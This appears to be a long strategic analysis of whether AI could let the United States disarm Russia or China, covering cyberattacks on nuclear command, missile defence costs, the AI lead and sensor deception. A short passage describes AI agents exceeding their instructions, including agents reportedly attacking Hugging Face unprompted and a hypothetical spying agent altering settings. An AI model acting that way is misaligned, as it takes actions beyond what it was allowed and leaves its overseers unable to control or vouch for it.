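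An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that AI favours cyberattackers because it can find flaws and work out how to combine them in hours instead of weeks or months, while defenders still have to test repairs and keep their systems running. An attacker that lost access could quickly find another way in. This argument is persuasive for military networks with many users and outside connections, such as those that manage supplies, but weaker for an isolated launch network, where an attacker that lost access might have to wait for another chance to tamper with equipment.

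The United States could not test its malware on the real Russian system, because Russia might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. It would have to practise on a copy, and Winter-Levy points out that a copy is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret network. AI could build copies faster and try thousands of variations on each. But if American intelligence did not know about a backup radio link, every copy would lack it.

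This makes the three successes in ten on the British test less impressive than they look. A criminal with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would have a 97% chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts, but a disarming strike allows only one attempt, at a set time. If the disruption came an hour early, it would warn the victim, and if it came ten minutes late, the order to retaliate might already have gone out. Future models will do much better on such tests, but the attacker's planners would still have to estimate the chance of success from tests on copies of the victim's systems.

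A president would therefore have to regard any strike that depended on the cyberattack as a gamble. Cyberattack is more attractive when added to a strike that might work without it, but American forces in 2026 cannot carry out such a strike on Russia, or on China once China is on alert.

### Retaliation after the leaders are lost

Even a fully successful cyberattack on the command system might not prevent retaliation, because a state can decide in advance what its forces should do if they lose contact.

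The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for this purpose. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) calls it semi-autonomous, though people often describe it as a machine that would launch missiles by itself. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the Soviet leadership. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

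Perimeter makes cutting off Moscow much less useful. An attacker that broke the link to the leadership and then exploded warheads on Russian soil would create the conditions under which the officer in the bunker receives authority to launch. The attacker would also have to disable Perimeter and the missiles at Yurya that appear to carry launch codes. Outsiders do not know how much of the Soviet design Russia still uses, and American planners could not safely assume that Russia had abandoned it.

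Each British missile submarine carries a sealed paper "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Hackers cannot alter the letter because it is on paper. The commander has to judge whether such an attack has happened before opening the letter, which may or may not order retaliation. Hays found no public evidence that American submarines carry similar instructions, although Schwartz and Horowitz note that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated the authority to launch in various circumstances.

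China is not publicly known to have either arrangement, and its practice of storing warheads separately suggests that its leaders prefer tight control. A blackout might therefore paralyse Chinese forces more thoroughly than Russian ones. But China could write sealed orders for its submarines within hours, possibly without the United States finding out, whereas building a quieter submarine takes years.

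Under these arrangements, a commander who has lost contact because of a broken antenna may wrongly conclude that the country has been destroyed, and an officer with authority to launch may misuse it. Governments usually accept such risks only when they fear losing control altogether, and American hacking would create that fear. They could also automate more of the launch decision, which would carry its own dangers.

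### When spying looks like an attack

States have good reasons to spy on each other's nuclear command systems. American officials would want to know whether Russia was preparing to launch, for example, and the answer might calm a crisis. But the access needed to read messages can often be used to block them too, and a state that discovers an intrusion may have no way to tell whether the intruder meant to spy or to disrupt its communications.

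The timing of a cyberattack would affect how the victim interpreted it. Hays imagines a Russian attack on the United States in which Russia spends months before the crisis hacking to map weaknesses in American nuclear command. American officers treat new intrusions, along with the movement of Russian missiles, as signs that an attack may be near. Russian officers would presumably draw the same conclusion about American intrusions. The grounds for using nuclear weapons in Russia's published deterrence policy also include actions that would disrupt its nuclear forces' ability to respond.

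Interference with warning sensors could be especially dangerous. If a satellite feed went blank during a crisis, Russian officers would have to decide within minutes whether the cause was a fault, a spy's mistake or the start of an attack. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had innocent causes, but the United States raised the alert level of some nuclear forces in response.

The problem gets worse when one system serves both conventional and nuclear forces. The American AEHF satellites are certified to carry nuclear orders, but the military mostly uses them for conventional communications. In a war over Taiwan, China would have an ordinary military reason to disrupt them, and Washington could see this as an attack on its nuclear command. Likewise, if American hackers tried to protect Guam by attacking the network that controlled China's DF-26 launchers, Chinese leaders might think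 that the United States was targeting the launchers with a nuclear role.

AI agents could add to the confusion by going beyond their instructions. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. If an agent sent to copy files from a Russian military network also began changing settings, officials in Washington might sincerely deny having ordered an attack, but Moscow would have little reason to believe them.

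Russian or Chinese leaders who found and removed malware from their command or warning systems still could not rule out hidden access elsewhere. They might disperse their launchers or give commanders more freedom to fire, and American intelligence could misread either step.

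## Missile defence against the warheads that survive

Russia has nearly 1,800 warheads on missiles or at bomber bases, and no existing defence could stop an attack with most of them. If an American first strike left Russia able to launch only ten, stopping those would be far easier. Pimpale calls missile defence "what makes the whole scheme viable", because a country that can shoot down the surviving warheads can tolerate an imperfect first strike.

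### Boost, midcourse and terminal defence

A missile with a range of 10,000 km flies for about 35 minutes. Its motors burn for the first three to five minutes, known as the boost phase. Satellites can easily see the flame, and one hit can stop all the warheads and decoys because the missile has not yet released them. But an interceptor has to reach the missile in time, which is difficult. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, estimates that satellites need about 30 seconds to detect a modern solid-fuelled missile, and that the defence needs another 15 seconds to work out where to intercept it. AI might save a few of those seconds, and could save more by replacing the officer who decides whether to fire. Even a hit might not destroy the warhead, which would fall short of its target and could still explode, perhaps in Canada if the missile was crossing the Arctic.

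In the midcourse phase, which takes up most of the flight, the warheads coast through space. Their paths are easy to predict, and the defence may have time for more than one shot. But there is no air to slow a light decoy balloon, so it travels as fast as a heavy warhead. Wright notes that decades of work have not solved the problem of telling them apart.

AI could probably help most with telling warheads from decoys. Software can compare the radar reflections, temperature and tumbling of hundreds of objects at once. Collins (2026), who directs the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that a new radar for distinguishing warheads from decoys had entered service. Two prototype satellites, due for launch in 2029, are meant to follow missiles from launch to impact and pick out the dangerous objects.

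In the terminal phase, the warheads fall back through the atmosphere. Air slows light decoys much more than warheads, which makes the warheads easier to identify. But by then the defence has very little time, and each battery can protect only the area around it. AI could help assign interceptors to warheads, and Collins reports that his agency is already introducing it for large raids.

### What 44 interceptors could stop

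The main American defence against intercontinental missiles is a midcourse system. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) counts 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which are designed to stop missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran, not Russia or China.

Pimpale gives these interceptors a 55% success rate, but the Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) lists 12 successes in 19 attempts, or 63%. American Machinist (2023) reports a 13th success in December 2023. If there were no other attempts in between, the rate is now 65%.

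If each interceptor has a 55% chance of stopping a warhead, four fired at the same warhead have a 96% chance of stopping it (1 − 0.45⁴). The 44 interceptors could engage 11 warheads at four per warhead, and would have about a 63% chance of stopping them all.

| Warheads fired | Interceptors for each | Chance all are stopped (55% success rate) | Chance all are stopped (65% success rate) | Average that get through (55% success rate) |
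|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | almost none |
| 11 | 4 | 63% | 85% | 0.5 |
| 22 | 2 | 0.7% | 6% | 4.5 |
| 44 | 1 | almost nil | almost nil | 20 |

The present system might therefore stop the two or three Chinese silo missiles that CSIS expects to survive, if each carried one warhead and no decoys. It would probably fail against the nearly 30 warheads that survive in CSIS's scenario of a larger Chinese force on high alert. A single Russian Borei-class submarine, with four warheads on each of its 16 missiles, could fire 64 warheads.

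Crews could defend against more warheads with the same number of interceptors by firing one, checking whether it hit, and firing again only after a miss. With up to four tries per warhead, they would use an average of 1.74 interceptors on each, so 44 interceptors would be enough for about 25 warheads. The chance of stopping all 25 would still be only 35%. This tactic requires time and a reliable way to recognise a hit, and AI could help with both.

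All these figures assume that interceptors fail independently, but the test record gives reason to doubt this. In three of the eight failed tests on the agency's list, in 2000, 2002 and 2013, the kill vehicle (the part that rams the warhead) did not separate from its booster. If there is a 20% chance that some hidden defect or unfamiliar decoy defeats every interceptor, the chance of stopping all 11 warheads falls from 63% to 50%, and the average number that get through rises from about 0.5 to 2.6. Buying more interceptors of the same design could not then raise the chance of stopping every warhead above 80%.

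Decoys also use up interceptors. If each of the 11 warheads came with nine decoys, the defence would face 110 objects. Software that correctly dismissed 90% of the decoys would leave about ten decoys alongside the 11 warheads, so the defence would have only two interceptors for each object. Its chance of stopping every warhead would fall below 10%. Dismissing 99% of the decoys would bring the chance back to about 50%. But if the software also mistook 5% of real warheads for decoys, there would be a 43% chance that it ignored at least one of the 11.

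### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger missile defence, which the Pentagon calls Golden Dome. It is meant to combine interceptors on land, at sea and in orbit, and to protect against Russian and Chinese missiles as well as North Korean ones. *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026) put the cost at about $185 billion through 2035.

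The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a missile defence system like Golden Dome would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. CBO had to devise its own design because the Pentagon has not published one. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the orbiting interceptors would account for $743 billion of the total and could engage only ten missiles launched at the same time. CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the forces they have now.

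Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, puts the cost of Golden Dome at $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Most of the spread comes from how many interceptors go into orbit. There may be none, because Guetlein has told Congress that the Pentagon will not put interceptors in orbit unless they prove affordable and it can build them in large numbers, as the magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO’s Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate* reports.

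In late 2026 Golden Dome is still mostly contracts, software and early tests. Twelve companies share $3.2 billion in contracts for orbiting interceptors, and the Space Force hopes to demonstrate one by 2028. *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests* (Mullick, 2026) reports that the two companies completed ground tests in August. The first large tests of the whole system concentrated on command software and the links between sensors and weapons (*Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, DefenseScoop, 2026). These are the parts that AI is most likely to improve quickly. A new ground-based interceptor that carries several kill vehicles is due in 2030.

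Money may run short before then. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the programme received $24.4 billion last year and requested $17.5 billion this year, almost all of it through a special budget procedure that lets the Republican majority pass extra spending. Senator Angus King said at a September hearing that protecting the whole country appeared to be "not in the cards".

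China may be working on orbiting interceptors too. In October 2026 a Chinese satellite reportedly fired a weapon at a missile launched from Earth, though it is unclear whether the test succeeded (Novelly, 2026, *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*).

### From Brilliant Pebbles to Brilliant Swarms

American planners proposed something similar in the 1980s. Brilliant Pebbles, part of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, would have put thousands of small interceptors in orbit to ram Soviet missiles. The United States never built it, and Pimpale blames the cost.

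Rockets have since become much cheaper, but this has a limited effect on the cost of the orbiting interceptors. CBO already assumes a launch price of $500 per kilogram, below what launches typically cost today, and at that price launches make up less than 5% of the total. Most of the money goes on building the satellites, at $22 million each.

The United States would need thousands of space-based interceptors because satellites in low orbits cannot stay above one place. In CBO's design, it would take 7,800 interceptors to keep 20 within reach of the launch sites, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles. The thin air at those heights also drags satellites down within about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000.

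Wright examined a recent proposal called Brilliant Swarms, from the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. It would use up to 2,000 satellites weighing only 40 to 80 kg each and cost $25 billion. Wright calculates that the kill vehicle alone would weigh about 95 kg, including the fuel it needs to chase a manoeuvring missile. The satellite also needs a booster to push the kill vehicle out of orbit and towards the target. The mass of that booster follows from the rocket equation:

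starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(Δv/u)

Here Δv is the change in speed and u is the speed of the exhaust. If the exhaust leaves at 3 km/s, a 3 km/s change requires a starting mass 2.7 times the final mass, but a 9 km/s change requires 20 times. An interceptor with less time or farther to go needs more speed, and so becomes heavier very quickly. Wright gives these results for 2,000 satellites facing a missile that burns for three minutes:

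| Arrangement | Time to decide | Speed change needed | Mass of each satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaced singly | none | 4.4 km/s | 855 kg |
| Spaced singly | 30 seconds | 6.6 km/s | 2,490 kg |
| Groups of five | none | 9.9 km/s | 19,900 kg |
| Groups of five | 30 seconds | cannot arrive in time | – |

Spacing the satellites singly makes them lighter, but in some places only one satellite could reach a missile. Two missiles launched together from such a place would be enough to get one through.

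Having AI make the decision instantly could cut the mass of a singly spaced satellite by about two-thirds. Wright doubts that firing so early would work well. The missile would have climbed less than 10 km since satellites first detected it, so the interceptor would need extra fuel to correct a poor estimate of where to meet it. An early shot might also waste scarce interceptors on a harmless launch. That risk would be small after an American first strike, when any missile rising from Russia would almost certainly be retaliation, but the poor estimate would still be a problem.

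AI might also help engineers design lighter parts for kill vehicles. Wright assumes that the kill vehicle's steering system weighs 14.5 kg. The American Physical Society used the same figure in a 2003 study, although it thought a system that light was impossible to build at the time. Commercial parts now come close to that weight.

### The cost-exchange ratio

The standard case against missile defence is that missiles are much cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them. Guetlein accepts this about current technology. He told the Senate that using multi-million-dollar interceptors against growing numbers of cheaper weapons was "an economically untenable proposition in the long term", and that Golden Dome aims to reverse this cost-exchange ratio.

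By CBO's figures, a defence able to engage ten missiles would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion per missile. If we assume, purely for illustration, that a Russian missile and its launcher cost $100 million, the United States would have to spend more than 700 times as much as Russia to keep up.

If a first strike destroyed 95% of Russia's missiles, Russia would have to build 20 more for one more to survive, while the United States would still need to stop only that one. The table assumes that the cost of the defence grows in proportion to the number of missiles it can engage. The last column applies the tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware that Pimpale expects from AI.

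| Share of missiles destroyed by the first strike | Missiles Russia must build for one more survivor | American spending per Russian dollar | The same if interceptors cost a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $743 | $74 |
| 90% | 10 | $74 | $7.40 |
| 95% | 20 | $37 | $3.70 |
| 99% | 100 | $7.40 | $0.74 |

The ratio favours the United States only in the bottom right-hand corner, where interceptors cost a tenth as much and the first strike destroys 99% of the missiles. Cheaper ground-based interceptors might reverse the ratio sooner. The Missile Defense Agency plans to test a prototype low-cost interceptor in 2028, though it may not be able to stop an intercontinental missile.

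Russia also has cheaper options than building missiles. If it sent more launchers on patrol and raised the share that survived from 5% to 10%, it would double the number of missiles the defence had to stop.

Pimpale suggests that AI could make about 100,000 orbiting interceptors affordable. At CBO's rate of 780 interceptors per missile, they could engage about 128 missiles at once, more than would survive most of the strikes considered so far. They would cost $2.2 trillion at today's estimated price. At a tenth of that price, they would cost $220 billion, plus about $44 billion a year to replace those that fell out of orbit. The United States could afford the lower price, but it would have to build and launch 20,000 replacements a year, and Russia and China would see the launches.

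### Salvos, faster missiles and manoeuvring warheads

Orbiting interceptors are weakest against many missiles launched together from one area. After a first strike, surviving crews on land might fire one at a time as orders reached them, giving fresh interceptors time to move overhead. But a Borei submarine could fire all 16 of its missiles in quick succession, which would exceed the capacity of CBO's $743 billion constellation.

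Russia and China could also shorten the boost phase. Wright cites Pentagon studies showing that a long-range missile could finish burning in less than a minute. An interceptor could launch no earlier than about 45 seconds after the missile, and it must hit at least five seconds before the missile's motors stop. It would therefore have less than ten seconds to travel hundreds of kilometres, which better software could not make possible. Other missile designs release the warheads while the last stage is still burning, so a late hit achieves little.

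Cheap boosters without warheads could draw off interceptors, and short-range missiles could destroy a few satellites just before they passed over a launch site. But these weapons would also have to survive the American strike, and their crews would have to coordinate with those launching the nuclear missiles.

Russia and China could use warheads that change course to evade ground-based interceptors. Midcourse defence is feasible largely because a coasting warhead follows a predictable path. Collins told Congress that the United States must now assume all enemy missiles can manoeuvre in every phase of flight. Russia is also developing weapons that avoid missile defences altogether.

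Fitting faster motors would mean designing, testing and building new missiles, probably over many years. Adding decoys to existing missiles should be quicker, and Russia could keep its best decoys out of flight tests.

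## How large the American AI lead is and how fast it could become weapons

Most of the equipment a disarming strike would need, from radar satellites to orbiting interceptors, does not exist yet. A lead in AI would help the United States only if it could build this equipment before Russia and China adapted. The American lead is a matter of months in AI models and more like years in computing power. AI in weapons already in service has so far made little difference to the nuclear balance.

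### AI models

An open-weight model's maker publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. The best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far they lag behind closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

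The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but it grows every day until someone releases a better open model, so an average is more informative. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap at four months for January to May 2026.

China is further behind in hacking, the ability most relevant to attacking command systems. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is about as capable at hacking as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. The British AI Security Institute tested two slightly older Chinese models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts their lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer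 and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could.

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the Pentagon used a model four months before its public release, while the Chinese army had nothing better than Kimi, a three-month public gap would become a seven-month military one. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, which would shorten the gap.

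Part of China's progress may come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies and security agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, replies that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is evidence that Chinese models do not depend entirely on distillation, but a single case is not enough to determine how much it helps. The extent of that help matters because China could not distil a secret American military model that it had no way to query.

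### Computing power

The American lead in computing power is much larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's biggest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They inferred how much electricity the buildings could use from the cooling units visible in satellite images, and which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that the operating chips were equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

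Huawei's Horinger site has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, or between 3% and 12% given the uncertainty about Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

Other Chinese sites may overtake it. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a report that Z.ai has finished, and partly switched on, a site that needs far more power and uses only Chinese chips.

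Chip production gives a broader comparison than any single building. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, each with about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, for roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, largely because export controls keep China from buying the machines that make the densest chips. This ratio only approximates the gap between the United States and China, since Nvidia sells chips to much of the world and China has other suppliers.

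China has plenty of data centre space for chips, but smuggling in memory to make more chips would not fill it quickly. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, compared with 56 in the United States. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-speed memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

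The American government could shrink this lead much faster by allowing chip sales to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in one year would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

More chips let a country run more copies of the same model. Suppose an AI system doing an engineer's work needs ten H100s. Colossus 2 could then run about 113,000 of these systems, and Horinger about 8,100. Even if China's models became as good as America's, China could still run far fewer copies to design decoys, satellites or anything else.

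### Russia's position

Russia trails both the United States and China. In September 2026, Herman Gref, who runs Sberbank, one of Russia's main AI developers, estimated that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, and Chinese ones about as far behind American ones. *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026), in the technology magazine Компьютерра, reports that he blamed a shortage of computing power, which limits how many experiments developers can run at once. Gref has an interest in blaming equipment rather than Russian engineers, but others describe the same shortage. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones struck Sberbank and Yandex data centres in October, when the industry was already short of chips and electricity.

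In the longer version of his argument, Pimpale treats Russia only as a target and expects its military to use open models several years behind the best. He seems to underestimate the models Russia could use. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) reports that companies choose Chinese models partly because they can run them on Russian equipment. The Russian military could also run a Chinese model only months behind the American ones, although it would have fewer chips.

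Russia has also put AI into weapons without having the best models. Kontur's *Russia's AI industry fuels the war*, a Ukrainian study of 106 Russian AI companies, finds that drone makers mostly use AI to navigate without GPS and to recognise people and vehicles. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) describes an attack on 6 July 2026 in which a drone with no link to its operator chose its own targets and killed three civilians. Software that can do this fits on a small chip, and Russia had a war in which to test it and was willing to use it.

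The United States has many advantages over Russia and China in conventional weapons, and its submarines are quieter. But its most capable AI models have not yet given it a satellite network that tracks missile trucks, a swarm that tracks submarines, or interceptors in orbit. Pimpale tries to determine whether they could do so in time.

### Pimpale's case for cheap weapons

In the longer version of his argument, Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038. By then, he expects AI to do most programming and routine office work, and much of the design of circuits, machinery and whole systems. One engineer could supervise many AI agents and do only what they could not, such as running physical experiments. In his shorter article, Pimpale argues that the leading country could then develop and build military hardware for about a tenth of today's cost, while its rival still paid today's price.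 The leading country could afford radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors all at once, and would improve them faster than the rival could devise countermeasures.

He expects the lead to grow. Rival companies have similar models today partly because researchers take secrets with them when they change jobs, and governments may put a stop to this. A country with better AI could also use it to improve the next generation. He estimates that turning a sufficient lead into a usable first-strike force would take two to five years. He is unsure whether the United States or China would be ahead, since China has more factories.

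His expectation about AI's abilities is reasonable and may even be cautious. He names physical reasoning as a weak point, but it is improving quickly. In Epoch AI's test of whether models can understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Designing a rocket motor is far harder than assembling furniture, but a model that could not manage the simpler task would be little use for weapons design.

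The tenfold fall in costs is harder to support. Pimpale points out that aerospace depends heavily on office work, citing the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and overheads such as lawyers, finance and sales make up another 21% or 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% is the cost of making and launching the products.

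Suppose AI made all the research, development and overheads free:

| Share of spending on production and launch | Fall in total cost | Further cut in production costs needed for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2 times | 80% |
| 31% | 3.2 times | 68% |

Even this overstates AI's effect, because part of the research budget pays for fuel, test sites and hardware. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut the cost of materials, components and factory work by two-thirds or more.

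Pimpale argues that much of this could happen, because a component's price includes its supplier's engineering. A star tracker, the camera a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Defence work also involves extra paperwork and staff with security clearances. These are good reasons to expect large savings on items made in small numbers, but they apply less to a constellation of thousands of identical interceptors, whose makers can already spread design costs over the production run.

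He also cites a 2021 study led by the computer scientist Edward Felten, which ranked aerospace manufacturing above 70% of industries in exposure to AI, about as high as real estate. Exposure measures how much AI's abilities overlap with the work people do, and is a weak guide to how much cheaper the product would become.

His assumption that the rival's costs would stay the same is the weakest part of the argument if the lead stays near its present size. If the United States needed two years to build its force and China was seven months behind, then for the last 17 months of the build China would have AI as good as what the United States started with, and could use it to make its own missiles and decoys cheaper. The assumption is much more plausible if the gap grows to several years, or if China has good models but too few chips to use them widely.

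### Factories, launches and procurement

Lower costs alone do not make a weapon arrive sooner. Pimpale acknowledges that AI would at some point stop speeding up a programme because people could not run experiments fast enough. He cites Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that speeding up one part of a job does not shorten the other parts.

A weapon that takes ten years to field might need four years for design, software and paperwork, and six for testing, building factories, production and launch. If AI reduced the first four years to four months, the weapon would still take more than six years. To field it in two years, the United States would also have to do the physical work 3.6 times faster. AI could help by planning tests and factory schedules, but a test that requires running an engine for 1,000 hours would still take almost six weeks.

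After 28 years of cancellations and delays, the first American satellites for tracking vehicles are still two years from launch. A shortage of engineers explains only part of the delay. AI could make the satellites cheap enough that Congress would be less likely to cancel them. Funding would still depend on an annual budget, though a government that feared losing a war might bypass its normal procedures.

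Launch is less of an obstacle for sensors than for missile defence. SpaceX's Starlink fleet grew by roughly 1,200 satellites a year in its first five years. At that pace, the United States would need less than two years to launch 2,100 small radar satellites, enough to match the system planned in 2007, provided it had already designed the satellites and built the factories.

At 1,200 a year, Pimpale's 100,000 orbiting interceptors would take more than 80 years to build. Even at ten times that rate, the constellation would level off at around 60,000, because each interceptor would fall out of orbit after about five years.

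It therefore seems possible for the United States to greatly improve its search from space in two to five years, if it starts with a large industrial base and faces few political obstacles. That seems far too short a time to build the missile defence that Pimpale regards as essential to the plan. A smaller defence might still be worth having if the first strike left only a handful of missiles.

### If AI automates AI research

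The strongest case for a decisive American lead depends on much faster progress than Pimpale assumes. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, they would help build better systems, which would speed up the research further. Suppose the United States reached this point six months before China, and its research then ran at ten times the usual pace. By the time China reached the same point, the United States would have made five years of ordinary progress, and its models would be far more capable than China's.

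China would then speed up too, but it might not catch up. Its lag would stay at six months only if it could run research as fast as the United States had. If progress depends on the number of experiments, as Gref believes, a country with a fraction of the chips would fall further behind. American companies would also have good reason to keep such models secret.

Evidence from 2026 shows that AI is doing more of the work in AI research, but it is much less clear whether the research is going faster. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI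 wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

These reports are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole project would go only about 35% faster, and waiting for computing power could cancel much of that gain. But the share at Anthropic rose very quickly, and at 90% the same calculation gives a tenfold speed-up. DeepMind's position may also be changing. According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published in late November that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

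In the example above, the United States would have AI five years more advanced after six months, but only six months of factory output for building hardware such as satellites. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to fill this gap, but they would also take time to build. Until then, the advantage would mainly be in software, such as cyberattacks, the analysis of sonar recordings and the recognition of launchers in images from existing satellites. Russia and China should therefore worry about a sudden American advance in hacking sooner than about 100,000 interceptors.

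### Hiding without the best AI

Many ways of hiding need no advanced AI. China can move a launcher into a tunnel, drape it in cloth or send more crews on patrol with its current technology, and it could do some of these things within days. An attacker whose satellites cannot see through the cloth may have to build new ones. The defender therefore has a time advantage even if it is behind in AI, as long as it notices that it needs to hide.

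The defender loses this advantage when the attacker can respond with software alone, and Pimpale's claim that the leader would adapt faster is strongest in such cases. For example, if better AI could recognise a disguised launcher in images that American satellites already collect, the United States might need only days to counter a disguise that had taken China months to prepare.

Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI also strengthens deception, and may therefore make war more uncertain. Software that searches for launchers has to infer where they are from indirect evidence. A defender who understands how it does this can feed it misleading evidence. The attacker may then be worse off than if it had known nothing, because it will be confident in a wrong estimate of where the launchers are.

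In an invented example, an American sensor network watches 1,000 heavy trucks in one region of China, ten of which are missile launchers. It checks each truck's shape on radar, its heat and its radio signals. Each check flags 90% of launchers and 10% of ordinary trucks, and the errors are independent. The network puts a truck on the target list only if all three checks flag it, so it lists about 73% of the launchers (0.9³) and 0.1% of the ordinary trucks (0.1³).

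China then fits 50 ordinary trucks with metal reflectors, heaters and transmitters, so that each check flags them 80% of the time. Later it orders the real launchers to keep their radios off, and the radio check then flags the launchers no more often than ordinary trucks.

| Situation | Launchers on the list | Other trucks on the list | Chance that a listed truck is a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
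| No deception | 7.3 | 1.0 | 88% |
| 50 trucks imitate launchers | 7.3 | 26.5 | 22% |
| The launchers also go silent | 0.8 | 26.5 | 3% |

If the network had learned its error rates before the deception began, it would still assign 88% confidence to every target. Firing six warheads at each listed truck, the Americans would use about 164 and probably destroy at most one launcher.

AI would help China make convincing decoys. Engineers could build an imitation of the American network and use AI to test thousands of combinations of heat, shape and radio traffic to find which ones fooled it. AI could also plan the decoys' journeys so that they left garrisons, stopped and refuelled as a real missile unit would. A model several months behind the best one might be good enough, because China knows how its own launchers behave and the Americans have to guess.

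The Americans might notice that the list had grown from about eight trucks to more than 25. They would then know that someone was deceiving them, but not which trucks were real, and that uncertainty might be enough to deter a strike. They could do better with a fourth sensor that China did not know about. If it flagged 90% of launchers and only 10% of the decoys and ordinary trucks, the share of real launchers on the list in the second row would rise from 22% to 71%. The network would still miss more than three of the ten launchers.

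## What Washington could do with a first-strike advantage

If American engineers solved enough of these problems, the president would have a plan with a good chance of destroying China's or Russia's nuclear forces. The president could carry it out, threaten to carry it out in order to win concessions, or keep it ready to limit the damage in a war that had already begun. A surprise attack in peacetime would require by far the most confidence in the plan.

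### A strike that nobody can rehearse

The United States can test its missiles over the ocean, its radar satellites on American trucks and its sonar on American submarines, but it cannot test the whole plan on the real enemy, so the president would have no full trials to go on. To be 95% sure that a system fails less than one time in ten, an engineer would need to see it work 29 times in a row, and to be equally sure that it fails less than one time in 100, 299 times in a row.

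Testing each part of a first strike separately would give Washington limited confidence in the whole, because nobody would have seen the parts work together. Suppose that finding launchers, trailing submarines, delaying the launch order, hitting silos and intercepting the surviving missiles each have a 95% chance of working. Even if they fail independently, a strike that needs all five has a 77% chance of success.

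AI could make it easier to test one part of the plan, which is locating China's launchers. Every day, the software could predict where each launcher was, and analysts could later check the predictions against spies' reports or intercepted messages. After a few years, the Pentagon would have thousands of results. But analysts could check only launchers that some other source had also found, so a launcher that every source had missed would not count as an error. Crews might also behave quite differently in a war.

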